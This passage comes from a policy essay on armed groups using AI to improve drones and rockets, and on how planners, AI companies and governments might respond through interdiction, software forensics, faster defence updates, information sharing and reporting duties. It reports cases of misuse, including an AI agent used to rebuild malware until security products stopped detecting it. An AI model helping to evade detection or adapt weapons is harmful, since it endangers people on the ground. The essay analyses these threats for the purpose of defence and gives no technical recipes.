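The Century Foundation gives reasons to expect only modest results from all such controls. Anyone with an internet connection and a credit card can buy most of the parts for an armed drone, and traders switch to another route when governments close one. Many parts come from China, so controls need Chinese cooperation. The researchers see some hope in China's recent restrictions on hobby drones and in the Gulf states' experience of Iranian drone attacks.

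In November 2025, the United Nations Security Council asked the experts who monitor its Yemen sanctions to report on supplies of dual-use components and chemicals. Britain drafted the resolution, which passed because China and Russia abstained instead of vetoing it. Planners can use this reporting to identify which parts are worth intercepting, although reporting alone doesn't stop shipments.

Planners can learn from the American campaign against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The United States spent billions of dollars on electronic countermeasures, surveillance and operations against supply networks, and fewer of its soldiers died. But a former bomb-disposal specialist told the Foundation's researchers that the threat to American troops ended only when the troops withdrew. Interdiction delays armed groups, and the delay matters more when a group's software is improving quickly.

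### What to look for in recovered software

Investigators who recover a weapon already trace its parts, and they now have more reason to study its software. Anthropic warns that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably indicates who is responsible, because individuals with AI can run operations that once needed many skilled people. Weapons investigators should be equally careful about treating good code as evidence that a foreign engineer wrote it. Similar code in two places could also wrongly suggest a link between groups, since two groups with no contact might get similar programs by asking the same model for the same thing.

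A captured computer could fill gaps in an AI company's records. Saved conversations might help the company find linked accounts, and test results would show whether the model's advice worked. Corrections to the code would suggest that somebody in the group understood it. Investigators should also keep every dated version of the code they find, because versions from before and after a group adopted AI would be some of the best evidence of uplift so far.

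Planners should pay particular attention to tools that work without an AI account. If the Yemen cell's simulation toolkit turned up in another country, it would mean a group could benefit from AI without using a model itself.

### Why defences need faster updates

New software can change how a drone or missile behaves without changing how it looks, and a group may be able to copy it to many weapons at once. Even a modest improvement can greatly increase the danger to people on the ground. If a defence that stopped 90 of every 100 missiles now stops 80, twice as many get through.

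Cyberattacks already show how AI can help attackers adapt to defences. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. Anthropic concludes that defenders now bear more of the burden. Armed groups can't change weapons as quickly, because they have to install the new software and usually test it. But ISWAP's riders reportedly learned to jump Nigerian trenches, a defence with no software, by their next attack.

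Armies should shorten the time between recovering a weapon and updating the defences against it. They also need protection that doesn't depend on predicting the weapon's next version. In the War on the Rocks article *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) draws on Ukraine's experience to recommend that likely targets adopt electronic countermeasures and subtle physical barriers.

### Who should act?

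Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, puts most of the responsibility on AI companies. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, he asks them to treat conventional weapons as similarly important to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to consider a threat's probability as well as its size. He wants stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. Both tasks are typical of weapons adaptation, but deminers also need translated manuals.

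Brobst's evidence is weaker than his proposals. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing, by Brobst's count, killed five. He attributes much of the difference to the Oklahoma City bombers' better knowledge and planning. They learned from military training, manuals and a novel. Their case shows that expertise can make an attack deadlier, but not that a chatbot could have supplied that expertise.

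Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, would restrict the use of AI models rather than their training. He wants Congress to make clear that deliberately retraining a model to facilitate violence is evidence of premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist organisation is material support for terrorism. He also wants companies that host open-weight models to monitor for abuse. He discloses that his company, Cinder, sells safety services to AI companies.

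Fishman worries more than Brobst about small groups that start with little, because he thinks AI can turn "non-engineers into builders". He expects them to use drones, so many would adapt commercial products. Criminal law might deter their supporters in America or allow prosecutors to convict them, but it would do little to stop a workshop in northern Yemen.

Juelich's proposals reflect her finding that Boko Haram used AI as an organisation. On the podcast, she calls for minimum safety standards across AI providers, so that a user whom one company refuses can't turn to another. She also wants companies to test their safeguards against organised groups, and she wants security agencies to trace which groups are training which. If agencies could identify the trainers who brought AI to ISWAP, they might learn where it will spread next.

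Tracing the people who train armed groups would miss groups that teach themselves. Akash Shah warns in GNET that more groups may follow the Yemen cell and the Russian drone team if the gap in AI governance is not closed. A good coding agent also needs less explanation from its user than the chatbots of 2023 did.

Juelich also wants a "fusion centre" to combine information from companies and governments. Rebecca Hersman, who has proposed one, told the Washington Examiner that cleared officials and company representatives could share threat information there and run classified tests of AI models. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) suggests a similar system within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism for sharing signs of model misuse as well as known extremist material. Combining information makes particular sense for detecting weapons adaptation, because one company may see a group's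 code, another its enquiries about parts and a customs service its shipments, each of which could look harmless alone.

Someone must also be able to interpret what the centre collects. Bacon wants intelligence agencies to hire dedicated AI specialists, because the average terrorism analyst can't keep up with both AI and armed groups. She admits these specialists can earn far more elsewhere.

### Must companies tell governments?

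In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report a user. OpenAI did not notify the police when it banned people who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The company says it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. That threshold may suit a threat to attack a school next week, but a workshop could spend a year improving a rocket without seeming to pose an imminent risk.

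Anthropic shared information about the Yemen case with public and private partners, according to Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI For Missile Guidance*. The company says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with Anthropic.

Recent American measures don't clearly change this. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said companies had a duty to report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The story's example is a test model that submitted visa applications, so the duty may not cover customers who use models to develop weapons. California makes large AI companies disclose how they assess the risks of AI escaping human control or aiding bioweapons, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains, but that list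 doesn't include rockets or drones.

A bill in Congress would require US intelligence agencies to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years, but Heath notes that it would impose no obligations on developers. Senator Hassan has promised to prioritize legislation on AI and terrorism when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*.

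Of the institutions Heath compares, only the EU's AI Office has real enforcement power, including the power to demand access to models. The EU's code of practice covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks but does not treat terrorism as a separate category. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it defines these largely by the harm they caused, so a failed rocket test would probably not count.

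Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for criminal misuse but does not name terrorism, and the country's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove terrorist content. Neither requires anyone to report someone who is developing weapons. The United Nations counterterrorism office has published a guide to AI and violent extremism, but it is voluntary and meant for practitioners.

A broad duty to report would also cause problems. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab considers the question after a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, whose perpetrator OpenAI had flagged beforehand. He argues that companies lack the context to judge the enormous amounts of fictional, emotional and hypothetical talk of violence that chatbots handle. Compulsory reporting could overwhelm the police and destroy users' trust, so he prefers voluntary protocols.

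A government could avoid much of this by requiring a report only after a company's own investigators had concluded that someone was developing weapons without authorisation. Anthropic described four weapons-development cases from a period of about nine months. It chose them as notable examples, so the true number may be higher, but it is probably tiny compared with the number of conversations that mention violence.

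### What planners would have to trade off

Assigning analysts to rockets leaves fewer to study biological weapons. Brobst is right that planners should consider probability, but that doesn't necessarily mean putting conventional weapons first. If AI added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people (both figures are invented), it would add 100 expected deaths a year, more than the 38 in the ISWAP calculation. Planners should assign the next analyst to the area where they would prevent the most harm, which may well be conventional weapons, since AI companies have already hired many specialists in mass-casualty weapons.

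The two kinds of work also overlap, because watching for smaller plots could give warning of larger ones. An article in TIME argues that someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a later biological attack.

Shorter warning times will tempt governments to act on weaker evidence. Planners should take reversible steps early, such as inspecting shipments and asking companies to preserve records, because inspecting the wrong shipment delays a trader by a few days. They should demand much stronger evidence for arrests and strikes. Bombing the wrong workshop, for example, kills people and may bring the group recruits.

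Information sharing can also continue after it is no longer needed. Bacon describes how cameras across Mogadishu, combined with AI that tracks vehicles and drivers, have made it much harder for al-Shabaab to use car bombs. She warns that governments also use such tools against political opponents. Chatbot conversations can reveal even more about a person than their car's route. Hersman's fusion centre would protect classified intelligence and companies' proprietary data, but users need protection too. Companies could share technical patterns freely but withhold users' names until an investigation finds good evidence against a particular person.

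### Two invented groups

A planner might face two threats in the same country. One is a movement with 300 rockets, a port, a workshop and a remote firing range, but only two programmers. The other is five people with no weapons or technical training who talk about carrying out a massacre. A planner who thinks AI mainly helps people build weapons from scratch might assign most of the available analysts to the five, because a model could supply much of what they lack.

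On the adaptation view, planners would focus first on the armed movement. They would record the time between launches, send recovered software to specialists and ask customs officers to look for rocket motors. Air-defence crews would prepare for more accurate rockets before seeing one. Planners would take little reassurance from the movement's shortage of programmers, but would consider the defection of its workshop's best mechanic a major gain.

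The five would still need watching, mostly by the police. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted by ADF, writes that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while raising the costs of an attack or the odds of getting caught may do more to deter a well-funded group. She was writing about biological threats, but the advice suits these two groups. The police shouldn't count on seeing the five's conversations with a chatbot. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) finds that the usual monitoring tools are not built to catch AI's role in a growing number of extremist incidents. Tip-offs from relatives and reports from chemical suppliers might work better.

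Either ranking could change within weeks. If the five bought drones and began practising with them, they would no longer be starting from nothing, and the planner should move them up the list without waiting for them to build anything. If the movement lost its port and workshop, its two programmers and their coding agent would have much less to improve.
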